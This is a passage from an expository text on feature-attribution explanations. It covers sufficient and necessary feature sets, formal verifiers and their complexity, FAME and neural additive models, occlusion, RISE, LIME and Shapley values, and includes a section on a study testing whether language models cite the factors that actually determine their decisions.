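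Indispensable features can reveal a flaw in a model. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a tree-based model to tell real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For one real 6, changing any one of many pixels near the edge of the image could change the prediction. The image generator sometimes left grey pixels at the edges, which rarely happens in the real images, and the model had learned to use this difference. By the argument above, each of these pixels belongs to every guaranteed sufficient set for the prediction, although none has anything to do with the shape of a 6.

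A feature can be indispensable without being sufficient. Mothilal and Tan (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use a small classifier with three yes/no features, which outputs 1 if

0.4x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.1x₃ ≥ 0.5

For the input (1, 1, 1), the sum is 0.6.

| Features changed to 0 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.2 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0.5 | 1 |
| x₃ | 0.5 | 1 |
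| x₂ and x₃ | 0.4 | 0 |

The minimal contrastive sets are {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}, so the minimal guaranteed sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃}. Both contain x₁, so it is indispensable. But x₁ contributes only 0.4, so it isn't sufficient without x₂ or x₃. In the loan example, the guarantor is sufficient for the approval but not indispensable.

Mothilal and Tan describe these cases in terms of causes. A but-for cause is a feature whose change alone would change the output, as with x₁ here. An actual cause, as they define it, only has to make a difference under some setting of the other features. For example, x₂ is an actual cause because it would decide the output if x₃ were 0. This broader definition also distinguishes the guarantor from the postcode in the loan table, where the two looked equally irrelevant. The guarantor decides the outcome when income is set to 0, whereas the postcode doesn't under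 any setting. But the definition only shows which features can matter, not how much each one does.

Mothilal and Tan measured a feature's necessity by how often changing it alone changes the output, and its sufficiency by how often the output stays the same when only that feature is fixed. They tested the top-ranked features of LIME and SHAP on income and credit data, and found that the top three were often neither necessary nor sufficient. On the income data and one of the credit datasets, changing the features outside the top three changed more decisions than changing any of the top three. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the features outside the top three offer more possible combinations of changes. Still, a high rank often did not mean that the decision depended on that feature.

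### Searching for sets that are both

Bharti and colleagues combine sufficiency and necessity in one objective. For a set S, they measure two gaps:

sufficiency gap = |f(x) − v(S)|

necessity gap = |v(all features outside S) − v(nothing)|

They then look for the set, among those up to a chosen size, with the smallest value of

α × sufficiency gap + (1 − α) × necessity gap

The weight α ranges from 0, where only necessity counts, to 1, where only sufficiency counts. With α = 0.5 and fair coin flips, the values for the approved loan applicant are as follows.

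| Set S | Sufficiency gap | Necessity gap | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.3125 |
| {C} | 0 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| {A, B} | 0 | 0.375 | 0.1875 |
| {A, C} | 0 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| {A, B, C} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best single-feature set is {C}. Among sets of up to two features, {A, C} and {B, C} tie for best, and they are the two minimal contrastive sets. {A, B} and {A, C} both have a sufficiency gap of zero, so sufficiency alone doesn't distinguish them. {A, C} scores better on the combined objective because removing it weakens the approval more.

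If the combined value is ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap is at most ε/(1 − α), because neither gap can be negative and so neither weighted term can be larger than the total. For {A, C}, both limits are 0.0625/0.5 = 0.125, which equals its necessity gap. The limits are less useful when the weights are uneven. With α = 0.9 and a combined value of 0.05, the necessity gap could be as large as 0.5.

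Bharti and colleagues also prove a result for average scores that resembles step 1 of the duality proof. Suppose a set S has a sufficiency gap of at most ε, whatever features we add to it, and a set T has a necessity gap of at most ε. If f(x) and v(nothing) differ by more than 2ε, S and T must share a feature. Otherwise S would lie entirely outside T, so keeping everything outside T would give a score within ε of f(x). That score is also within ε of v(nothing) because T is necessary on average, so f(x) and v(nothing) could differ by at most 2ε.

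The condition about adding features is needed because, when removal averages over random values, adding a feature at its true value can lower the score, as high debt did in the previous section. If both S and T keep their small gaps when we add features, their union is both sufficient and necessary on average. Because S and T overlap, the union's size is less than the sum of theirs.

#### Haemorrhages that a sufficient set leaves out

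In one experiment, Bharti and colleagues explained the predictions of a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. They removed pixels by replacing them with the average value at the same position in the training scans. For each scan, they searched for three sets of pixels, one using sufficiency alone, one using necessity alone, and one weighting both equally.

The sufficient sets covered one or two areas of bleeding but never all of them. In one patient with bleeding in both frontal lobes, the sufficient set included only the left side, where one of the larger areas was. The set found with the combined objective closely matched the necessary set, which covered all the bleeding on both sides. The network's evidence on the right side was redundant, so a doctor who saw only the sufficient set might wrongly think that the network had missed the bleeding there.

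The experiment is good evidence that sufficiency alone can leave out features that influence the score. It is weaker evidence for combining the two criteria, because necessity alone found nearly the same pixels. The no-information level is also a problem, because the network gives the average scan a score of about 0.64. With an ordinary threshold of 0.5, it would still classify a scan as showing bleeding after all the visible bleeding was removed. The sets are necessary for the score to differ from the no-information level, but removing them wouldn't change the decision.

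Bharti and colleagues found something similar with a network that detects smiles. The sufficient set covered only the mouth. When a generative model redrew the mouth to fit the rest of the face, it consistently drew a smile again, presumably because the cheeks and eyes still indicated one. The necessary set also covered the dimples and eyes, and when the model redrew all of these regions, half of the faces no longer smiled. This set was also sufficient, so searching only for a necessary set would again have been enough to find it.

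#### Adding necessity to explanations of time series

*Beyond Sufficiency* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a necessity test to a method for explaining classifiers of time series, such as recordings of brain activity or movement. The resulting method, TimePNS, first learns a mask that keeps the parts of a recording that preserve the prediction, along with a model of hidden factors that could have produced the recording. It then changes these factors one at a time, measures how far the classifier's confidence falls, and adjusts the mask to favour the parts that matter most.

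One recording from an epilepsy dataset shows why this can help. TimePNS and two older methods, TimeX and TimeX++, each selected half of the recording, and each selection was enough to preserve the prediction. Removing TimeX's selection lowered the confidence by only 0.001, compared with 0.514 for TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. The half that TimeX left out therefore supported the prediction just as well as the half it selected.

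That is one hand-picked recording, but the broader results agree with it. On all three real datasets, the necessity stage made the selected parts both more necessary and more sufficient, so the two goals didn't conflict there. Ma and colleagues also compared the parts that only TimePNS selected with those that only an older method selected. In most comparisons, replacing the parts unique to TimePNS with random values changed the prediction more.

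On all three synthetic datasets, where the decisive regions are known, TimePNS had higher precision than TimeX, meaning that a larger share of what it selected was decisive. But on two of them it had lower recall, meaning that it found a smaller share of the decisive regions. On one of those two, precision rose from 0.83 to 0.92 while recall fell from 0.39 to 0.32. A test that changes one factor at a time could produce this pattern, because a factor with a backup looks unnecessary, as the guarantor did in the loan table.

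Ma and colleagues' motivating example also shows how weak mask-based sufficiency can be. In a heart recording, a raised segment indicates a heart attack, and a matching dip appears in the opposite leads. They suppose that either pattern alone preserves the diagnosis, but that masking the raised segment changes it even though the dip remains. The duality rules this out for guaranteed sets, because a sufficient set within the dip would have to overlap with a contrastive set within the raised segment, and the two patterns share no features. It can happen with masks if the rest of the recording counts against a heart attack.

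### Do language models cite the factors that matter?

A language model can explain its own decision by listing the factors behind it. A reader might take the list to mean that the decision would change without these factors, or that these factors alone would produce it. In September 2026, *Necessary or Sufficient?* by Pawar and colleagues tested both interpretations.

The experiments used two tasks with made-up data. In one, the model read a client profile with 18 features, such as age, income and financial goals, and chose one of 13 financial advisors. In the other, it read a chatbot prompt and rated its risk from 1 to 5. Each prompt contained an ordinary request and three or four risky segments, such as a request for illegal advice or an attempt to get around the chatbot's rules. Each task had 100 cases. The model had to choose from a fixed list the three factors that had influenced it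 most and rank them.

To score a factor's necessity, the researchers changed only that factor and recorded how often the output changed over three trials. For clients, they replaced the value with a very different one, such as an income from the opposite end of the scale. For prompts, they deleted the segment. To score sufficiency, they kept the factor, removed the others, and recorded how often the output stayed the same. They always kept the list of advisors and the ordinary request in place.

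The eight "models" were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort, so half of each average comes from GPT-5.4. The researchers compared rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. In a ranking of three factors, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.5.

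| Measure | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Cited order and necessity, average correlation | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Cited order and sufficiency, average correlation | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Necessity and sufficiency, range of correlations across models | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.38 to 0.87 |
| Cases where an uncited factor was more necessary than the weakest cited one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Cases where an uncited factor was more sufficient than the weakest cited one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

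The order in which models cited factors was better than random but far from reliable, and its reliability varied a lot between models. When rating prompts, Haiku 4.5 cited factors in an order that had almost no relation to their necessity (0.014), while Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.711 for necessity and 0.755 for sufficiency. More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to cite. At its highest reasoning setting, it left out a more sufficient factor in 40% of advisor choices, down from 76% without reasoning. The order in which it cited factors did not improve steadily with more reasoning.

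The low agreement between necessity and sufficiency limits how well any explanation could do on this test. The models had to consider both whether the outcome would change if a factor were different and whether the factor alone would determine the outcome, then give a single ranking. In the advisor task, the two criteria ordered the cited factors quite differently, so no single ranking could have matched both closely. Asking for two separate rankings would be a fairer test.

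The test may inflate the rates for uncited factors. For a client profile, it compares the strongest of 15 uncited features with the weakest of the three cited ones, and each score comes from only three trials, so a few of the 15 might come out ahead by luck. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge that the number of alternatives partly explains why the rates are lower for prompts. In their comparison of group averages, the three cited client features changed the output in 58.4% of trials, and the three most necessary uncited ones did so in 56.1%. The cited features were therefore about as influential as the top uncited ones, even though picking the uncited ones by score favored them.

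A factor's necessity score also depends on how much its replacement differs from the original. In a separate check on prompts with two of the Claude models, replacing the first-cited risk with a segment from a contrasting category changed the rating in 70.6% of trials, while rewording the same kind of risk changed it in 31.1%.

The names of these scores come from Judea Pearl. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) sets out his definitions, which are slightly different. The probability of necessity is the chance, in cases where the factor and the outcome are both present, that the outcome would disappear without the factor. This is close to what Pawar and colleagues measured. The probability of sufficiency is the chance, in cases where both are absent, that introducing the factor would produce the outcome. Pawar and colleagues instead started with cases where the factor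 was present and removed the other factors, which is closer to the sufficient sets of the previous section.

Changing one factor at a time has the same weakness here as in the loan table. Suppose a prompt contains both a harmful request and an attempt to get around the chatbot's rules, and either one is enough for a rating of 5. Deleting only one of them leaves the rating at 5, so both get a necessity score of zero. A model that correctly cited them as its two main reasons would then get no credit unless the researchers deleted both segments together.

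## Finding feature sets with a proof

Changing a feature a few times can suggest that a decision depends on it, but to show that a set of features guarantees the decision, we have to cover every combination of values the other features can take. For the loan form, we can check all 16 possible applications. A small greyscale image has 784 pixels with many possible values each, which is too many combinations to check one by one. Methods that find guaranteed sufficient sets for such models use a verifier, a program that either proves that no allowed input changes the decision or finds one that does.

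### Freeing one feature at a time

The basic procedure starts with every feature fixed at its actual value, which guarantees the decision but explains nothing.

1. Free one feature, so that it can take any allowed value.
2. Ask the verifier whether any input that agrees with x on the features still fixed gets a different decision.
3. If there is no such input, leave the feature free. Otherwise, fix it again.
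4. Move on to the next feature, until every feature has had a turn.

*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) credits this approach for neural networks to Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019). For the loan applicant with all four features, the answer depends on the order in which we free them.

| Order | Feature freed | Still fixed | Can the decision change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
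| A, B, C, D | A | {B, C, D} | no | stays free |
| | B | {C, D} | no | stays free |
| | C | {D} | yes | fixed again |
| | D | {C} | no | stays free |
| C, A, B, D | C | {A, B, D} | no | stays free |
| | A | {B, D} | yes | fixed again |
| | B | {A, D} | yes | fixed again |
| | D | {A, B} | no | stays free |

The first order gives {C} and the second gives {A, B}, so the order decides which of the two minimal sets we find.

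One pass is enough because freeing more features only adds to the allowed inputs. If some input changed the decision when we freed C, freeing C at the end would still allow that input, so C has to stay fixed. The procedure needs *n* checks for *n* features. This shortcut doesn't work for probabilistic sets, as the payment example showed.

To get a small set, we should free the least important features first. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is circular, because we were supposed to learn which features are important from the explanation.

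Features that can each be freed alone can't always be freed together, so we can't save time by checking them all separately and freeing every one that passes. In the loan example, A can be freed alone because the guarantor still secures the approval, and C can be freed alone because income and low debt still secure it. If we free both, the applicant may have neither a steady income nor a guarantor, and the lender refuses such an applicant. All four features pass the separate check, so freeing every one that passes would leave the empty set, which doesn't guarantee the approval.

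Separate checks can, however, identify the indispensable features, which we can then fix all at once. For the refused applicant with low debt but no steady income and no guarantor, separate checks show that A and C are both indispensable, and {A, C} is the complete answer.

### How a verifier checks a network

Many neural networks are built from ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output it if it is positive and zero otherwise. Apart from this on/off switch, the calculation is linear, so a verifier can describe the network with linear equations and inequalities plus one yes/no variable per neuron. The verifier then adds constraints that hold the fixed features at their values, keep the free ones within their ranges, and require some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one. A mixed-integer linear programming solver searches for an input that satisfies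 all the constraints. If it proves that none exists, the fixed features guarantee the decision.

This is exact but slow, because each yes/no variable can double the number of cases. A cheaper approach computes only a range for each neuron. Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, illustrate it with a network that has two inputs, u and v:

p = max(0, u + v) and q = max(0, u − v)

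score for class 1 = p + q

score for class 2 = p − q

The input u = 0.7, v = 0.2 gives scores of 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts class 1. If u stays at 0.7 and v takes any value from 0.2 to 0.5, then p lies between 0.9 and 1.2, and q between 0.2 and 0.5. Class 1 therefore scores at least 1.1 and class 2 at most 1.0, which proves that u alone guarantees the prediction.

If v could go up to 0.6, the same calculation would give at least 1.0 for class 1 and at most 1.2 for class 2, which doesn't prove that class 1 wins. Class 1 would still win, because the two scores differ by 2q, which is at least 0.2. The ranges are too wide because they combine the lowest p, which occurs at v = 0.2, with the lowest q, which occurs at v = 0.6. Bounds like these never certify a false guarantee, but they can leave a feature fixed that could have been free.

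Gomes and colleagues try the bounds first and run the exact solver only when the bounds fail.

### How hard the problem is in theory

Computer scientists sort problems into classes by how the work grows with the size of the input. P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. NP contains those where every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP contains those where every "no" answer does. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ. If they do, no polynomial-time method solves an NP-complete problem.

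Checking whether a feature set guarantees a decision is in coNP, because a single counterexample proves that it doesn't. Checking whether a contrastive set of at most *k* features exists is in NP, because an input that differs from the original in at most *k* features and gets another decision proves that one does.

Finding the smallest guaranteed sufficient set is harder. We ask whether there is a set of at most *k* features that, when fixed, keeps the decision the same for *every* choice of values for the others. Such "there is … such that for every …" questions belong to a class called Σ₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe is larger than both NP and coNP. Even given the right set, we still have to check it against every allowed input.

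Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, bring together earlier results and their own for several kinds of model.

| Task | One decision tree | One linear model | Ensemble of trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient set | P | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimum contrastive set | P | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
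| Find a minimum sufficient set | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

A decision tree tests features of the input in sequence, and each path through the tree ends in a leaf that gives the decision. To find a minimum contrastive set, we can go through the leaves that give a different decision, count how many features we would have to change to reach each one, and choose the leaf with the lowest count. Finding a minimum sufficient set is hard even for a single tree, because the set has to rule out all of those leaves at once, and there may be very many ways to do that.

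A *minimal* sufficient set is much easier to find. Each check takes polynomial time for a decision tree, so the one-pass procedure does too, but for a neural network each of the *n* checks is a coNP-complete problem.

Checking a sufficient set also gets harder as an ensemble includes more models. The check is easy for one linear model but coNP-complete for an ensemble of two. For tree ensembles, it takes polynomial time for any fixed number of trees, but the exponent grows with that number. Bassan and colleagues therefore suggest using a few deep trees rather than many shallow ones if people will need explanations.

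#### Probabilistic sets

Allowing some failures makes sets smaller but harder to find. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most *k* features exists is NP^PP-complete whenever 0.5 ≤ δ < 1. PP contains problems of deciding whether more than half of a possibly enormous number of cases pass some test. NP^PP contains problems that would be in NP if we could solve any PP problem in a single step. The NP part comes from searching through the possible sets, and the PP part from working out the probability for each one.

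In practice, we can estimate the probability by sampling. Suppose we want to tell sets that keep the decision with probability at least δ from those that keep it with probability below δ − γ, and we accept either answer for sets in between. Wäldchen and colleagues show that 2 ln 3 / γ² random inputs, rounded up, are enough to be right at least two thirds of the time. For γ = 0.1, that is 220 inputs. Repeating the test makes errors as rare as we like.

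Sampling doesn't help with the search. Wäldchen and colleagues also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set whose size is within a factor of d^(1−α) of the minimum, where *d* is the number of features and α is any number between 0 and 1. When *d* is 1,000 and α is 0.1, that factor is about 500. Returning all the features gives a set at most *d* times the minimum size, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee much better than that.

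The proof starts from satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of whether any assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true.

1. Build a classifier that outputs 1 if the formula is true or if every feature in a long extra block is 1. Explain its output for the input in which every feature is 1.
2. Represent each variable in the formula by several copies, and count the variable as true only if all its copies are 1. A variable is then true if we fix its copies and almost certainly false if we leave them random.
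3. If some assignment satisfies the formula, we can fix the copies of its true variables. This fairly short set keeps the output at 1 with high probability.
4. If no assignment does, only the extra block can keep the output at 1, so a sufficient set needs nearly all of it.

We can make the block far longer than the short set, so even a very rough estimate of the minimum size would show whether the formula is satisfiable.

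These results describe the worst case, and Wäldchen and colleagues stress that people regularly solve problems that are NP-hard in general. Marques-Silva (2022) argues this more forcefully in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, noting that modern satisfiability solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables. He also reports that guaranteed explanations for random forests, a kind of tree ensemble, took less time to compute than heuristic ones. NP-hardness alone is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a method, but this evidence doesn't show how large a neural network a verifier can handle.

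### Averaging over inputs makes it easier

*Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that some of these problems become tractable if we explain a model's behaviour across a distribution of inputs instead of one prediction. For a single decision tree with independent features, finding a minimal probabilistic set for one input is NP-hard, but finding one for the average over all inputs takes polynomial time. If the distribution is a fixed dataset, the averaged problem takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks. The single-input problem remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

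The difference comes from monotonicity. Fixing another feature never lowers the averaged probability, but it can lower the probability for one input. Removing one feature at a time is therefore sure to find a minimal set only for the average.

Minimum sets remain hard to find, but a second property lets us approximate them. With independent features, the averaged probability is supermodular, meaning that a feature adds at least as much when more features are already fixed. In the loan example with fair coin flips, the average is 17/32 with nothing fixed, 18/32 with either A or B fixed, and 20/32 with both. Fixing B adds 1/32 on its own but 2/32 once A is fixed, because low debt helps only applicants with a steady income.

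For contrastive sets, the averaged probability of changing the decision is submodular, meaning each feature adds less as the set grows. Repeatedly adding the most useful feature therefore gives a set whose size is within a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of rows in the dataset, compared with the smallest possible set. The approximation for sufficient sets is weaker and depends on how much a feature's contribution varies with the other features. For one input, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any bounded factor unless P = NP, even with one row of data.

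The results for datasets are correct but have limited use, because the guarantee covers only rows in the dataset. As with conditional removal, the only row that matches an applicant's income may be the applicant's own. If every applicant has a different income, income alone counts as sufficient for any model, even one that ignores income.

### Proofs for real networks

Guarantees that cover every allowed value are still limited to very small networks. Gomes and colleagues tested networks with 3 to 8 layers and at most 16 neurons per layer. The hardest case was a six-layer network with eight neurons per layer that classified MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Explaining 20 images took 9,171 seconds with the solver alone. Computing bounds first reduced this to 2,513 seconds, or about two minutes per image. The solver's time fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13, so almost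 all the remaining time went to other steps, such as computing bounds and updating the equations. For some of the smaller networks, this extra work made the whole process slower.

Queiroz and colleagues split a feature's range into smaller parts and simplify the network separately for each. This reduced the time by more than 40% for deeper networks on some datasets, but often increased it for smaller networks.

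Most work on larger networks proves something weaker. Each free feature can move only a small distance ε from its actual value, so a set S is sufficient within ε if

x′ gets the same decision as x, for every x′ that agrees with x on S and differs from it by at most ε in every other feature

Researchers call these distance-restricted explanations. Boumazouza and colleagues treat VeriX+, a 2024 method of this kind, as the state of the art. VeriX+ uses an exact verifier, Marabou, and tests features in groups, splitting a group in half when the test fails.

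#### FAME

FAME frees many pixels at once without the error described earlier, because it adds up their possible effects. Within the allowed region, it computes an upper bound on each rival class's lead over the predicted class. The bound is a linear function of the pixels. For rival class *i*, let b_i be the value of this bound at x, which is negative if x is safely classified, and let c_ij be the most that freeing pixel *j* can add to it. The whole set A of pixels can be free if

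b_i + the sum of c_ij over all pixels j in A ≤ 0, for every rival class i

We can think of −b_i as a limit and c_ij as an amount that counts against it. Boumazouza and colleagues give an example with two rival classes and three pixels.

| Pixel | Cost for rival 1 (budget 10) | Cost for rival 2 (budget 20) | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.3 |

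FAME frees pixel 3 first, because that pixel uses the smallest share of a budget, and then frees pixel 1. The totals are now 5 and 11. Freeing pixel 2 as well would raise the total for rival 1 to 12, which is over budget, so pixel 2 stays fixed.

The bounds are loose when every pixel can vary, so FAME computes them while letting only a limited number of pixels vary at once. After freeing a batch of at most that many pixels, it computes new bounds and looks for another batch. It then tests the remaining pixels one at a time. An optional last stage uses VeriX+ to remove any pixels the bounds couldn't rule out.

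The comparison covered a fully connected network (FC) and a convolutional one (CNN) for each of MNIST and GTSRB, a collection of traffic signs, with ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.01. The results are averages over images for which the empty set was not sufficient.

| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-FC | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225 features, 8.8 s | 224 features, 13.7 s |
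| MNIST-CNN | 160 features, 56.7 s | 122 features, 5.6 s | 114 features, 33.8 s |
| GTSRB-FC | 313 features, 56.2 s | 333 features, 5.3 s | 333 features, 9.3 s |
| GTSRB-CNN | 338 features, 185.0 s | 322 features, 7.4 s | 322 features, 138.1 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks, by a factor of 25 on GTSRB-CNN. Its sets were also smaller on three of them, even though only VeriX+ guarantees a minimal set. A minimal set is one from which no feature can be removed, so a different set can still be smaller.

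Boumazouza and colleagues write that FAME consistently produces smaller explanations, but on GTSRB-FC its sets were about 6% larger. A single round of FAME averaged 243 features on that network, fewer than repeated rounds did, even though they are supposed to improve on it.

The last stage, which makes the sets minimal, changed them little. On GTSRB-CNN, it increased the average time from 7 to 138 seconds without making the sets noticeably smaller. FAME's bounds were therefore good enough for these networks, but the networks are tiny. MNIST-FC has two hidden layers of ten neurons each and is 93.8% accurate, which is poor for this task.

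Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a larger network, ResNet-2B, which has five convolutional layers and classifies photographs from CIFAR-10. They allowed each colour value to change by at most 2/255. The exact methods ran out of time or memory. A single round of FAME freed about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, but repeated rounds freed 476 on average, in about 32 minutes per image on a powerful graphics processor. They report an average of 241 free pixels for the full procedure. Its last steps can't reduce the number of free pixels, so the two averages probably cover different images. By either average, the explanation includes more than half of the photograph.

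#### Networks that add up separate features

Some networks are much easier to explain because of how they are built. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up the results:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) shows how to find a *minimum* sufficient set for such a model, again within a distance ε. For each feature, a verifier computes how far the score could fall if that feature were free. Since the features don't interact, these drops add up, so the best strategy is to free the features with the smallest drops first.

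Suppose the score is 5.5 above the threshold and four features could lower it by 1, 2, 2 and 5. We can free the first three, for a total drop of 5, and keep only the last. The one-feature-at-a-time procedure might instead start by freeing the last feature. That would leave a margin of only 0.5, so the procedure would have to keep the other three.

Once the features are in order, a binary search finds the cutoff, so the number of checks on the whole model grows logarithmically with the number of features. The experiments used three tabular datasets, two of them about credit. The ordinary procedure, used for comparison, freed features starting with those the output seemed to depend on least.

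| Dataset | Minimum-set method | One feature at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 3.8 features, 133 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 features, 318 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

On FICO HELOC, a dataset of home-loan applications, the new method was slower but found much smaller sets. On the credit data, the ordinary procedure already found sets of nearly the minimum size when it went through the features in a good order. Going through them in the order listed gave sets averaging 12.4 features.

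Bassan and colleagues also tested whether the verifier was necessary. They replaced each of its checks with 1,000 evenly spaced sample values, which took only five to seven seconds per explanation. The resulting sets looked better because they were smaller, but the verifier confirmed that only 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on FICO HELOC guaranteed the decision. This is strong evidence for using a verifier even when each feature's effect can be plotted as a simple curve.

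### What a small region leaves out

In the loan example, every feature is 0 or 1. If ε is less than 1, no feature can change, so the empty set is sufficient for every decision. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show whether the lender looked at the income, the guarantor or the postcode.

The same can happen with images. If a network's prediction stays the same under every change of up to ε, the empty set is sufficient, however much the prediction depends on the picture. Increasing ε allows more inputs, so a set that is sufficient for a large ε is also sufficient for a smaller one, but the reverse may not hold. The minimum size of a sufficient set therefore never shrinks as ε increases. A small explanation may mean that the network relies on few pixels, or only that the chosen ε was small.

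Free pixels also keep most of their information. With ε = 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a white pixel in a handwritten 7 can fall only to 0.95, so a person could still read the 7 even if every pixel were free. A distance-restricted set shows which pixels need protection from small disturbances, and in this respect it has more in common with gradients than with removal. The loan explanations show which features are enough when the others could take any value.

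The restricted guarantee is the right one for some purposes. For example, an engineer may want to know which parts of a traffic sign a little sensor noise could affect. An image that has barely changed is also less likely to be off-distribution. A guarantee over all possible pixel values has to hold even when the rest of the photograph is random static, so the feature set might need to include almost every pixel.

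Neither kind of proof is available for the largest models. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers don't yet scale to state-of-the-art networks, though they have improved quickly in recent years.

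## Occlusion and perturbation scores

A verifier can prove what a small network will do, but people usually explain a large image classifier by covering part of the image and measuring how far the model's score for its prediction falls. This method gives each feature an importance score without access to the model's internals. These importance scores have a precise but limited connection to sufficient and necessary sets.

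### Removing one feature at a time

Let v(S) again be the score a method assigns when it keeps the set S. Then

occlusion score of feature i = v(all features) − v(all features except i)

A feature with a positive score supported the prediction, and one with a negative score counted against it. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) replace the feature with zero and note that the score then equals the feature's value times its average gradient between zero and that value.

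Zeiler and Fergus slid their grey square across a photograph and drew two maps, one showing the probability of the correct class for each position of the square and the other showing the most probable label. In a photograph of a car, the strongest response inside the network was to text on the car, but covering the wheel lowered the probability most. In another photograph, the strongest response was to people's faces, but the prediction depended on the dog. A strong response inside the network therefore doesn't show what the output depends on, which is a good reason to test the output directly.

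Covering the dog's face with a grey square changed the label from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball", so the covered features form a contrastive set, provided grey is an allowed value. If the whole square is one feature, that feature belongs to every guaranteed sufficient set. If each pixel is a separate feature, we can conclude only that every guaranteed sufficient set contains at least one of the covered pixels.

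A drop that leaves the label unchanged proves neither, although a different replacement might still change the label. A score of zero proves even less. In the loan example, all four features score zero because the lender ignores the postcode (D) and A, B and C each have a backup. Covert and colleagues warn that correlated features can score near zero for a similar reason, even if they matter a great deal as a group.

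Removing features in pairs would reveal the backups here, since removing A and C together lowers the score from 1 to 0. But a photograph cut into 196 patches has 19,110 pairs, and finding some backups requires removing three or more patches at once.

### Other summaries of the same scores

Occlusion uses very few of the 2^*d* values of v(S). Covert and colleagues show that several well-known methods summarize the same values in different ways. The simplest alternative starts from nothing and adds one feature:

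include-one score of i = v(only i) − v(nothing)

With zeros as the baseline, this method gives the approved loan applicant's guarantor (C) a score of 1 and every other feature a score of 0. It finds features that are sufficient alone but misses A and B, which are sufficient only together.

#### Random masks

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, average over many random removals:

RISE score of i = average of v(S) over random sets S that contain i

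One perturbation method runs the model on many randomly masked copies of the image and adds up the masks, each weighted by the model's score for that copy. It then divides the sum by the number of masks and by their average value. Regions that tend to be visible when the score is high appear bright in the resulting map.

RISE creates each mask from a coarse grid of cells, keeping each cell with a fixed probability. It then enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. The enlarged masks have soft edges, so they dim many pixels instead of removing them. Masking each pixel independently would work badly, because there are too many possible masks and because small changes to scattered pixels can sharply alter a network's score.

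In one photograph of sheep, a ResNet-50 network also detected a cow. The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the only black sheep, which suggests that the network had seen few black sheep in training.

RISE can give a positive score to a feature the model doesn't use. In the loan example, with each feature kept half the time, the unused postcode gets 5/8 because that is the model's average score over all sets that include it. The guarantor gets 1 and the other two features get 3/4, so the ranking is sensible, but the postcode's 5/8 does not mean that it is fairly important.

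#### A linear fit

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a linear model to the scores around one prediction:

v(S) ≈ b₀ + the sum of b_i over all features i in S

The user chooses the weight of each set S in the fit, and can add a penalty that pushes small coefficients b_i to zero. Covert and colleagues prove that, without the penalty, changing only the weights can turn LIME into several other methods.

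| Sets that count in the fit | What each coefficient equals |
|---|---|
| only those missing at most one feature | the occlusion score |
| only those keeping at most one feature | the include-one score |
| all sets equally | average score with the feature minus average score without it |
| all sets, with the largest and smallest counting most | the Shapley value |

Game theorists call the third quantity the Banzhaf value. For the loan applicant it is 1/4 for A and B, 3/4 for C and 0 for D, with b₀ = 0. The fitted model predicts 0.5 when we keep A and B, although the true score is 1, and it predicts 1.25 when we keep everything. No linear model could match all 16 scores, because the effect of a steady income depends on whether the applicant also has low debt.

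#### All orders of adding features

We compute Shapley values by adding the features one at a time, recording how much each one changes the score, and averaging each feature's changes over every possible order. D never changes the loan score, so we can ignore it and list the six orders of the other three features.

| Order | Feature that secures approval |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
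| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | C |
| C, B, A | C |

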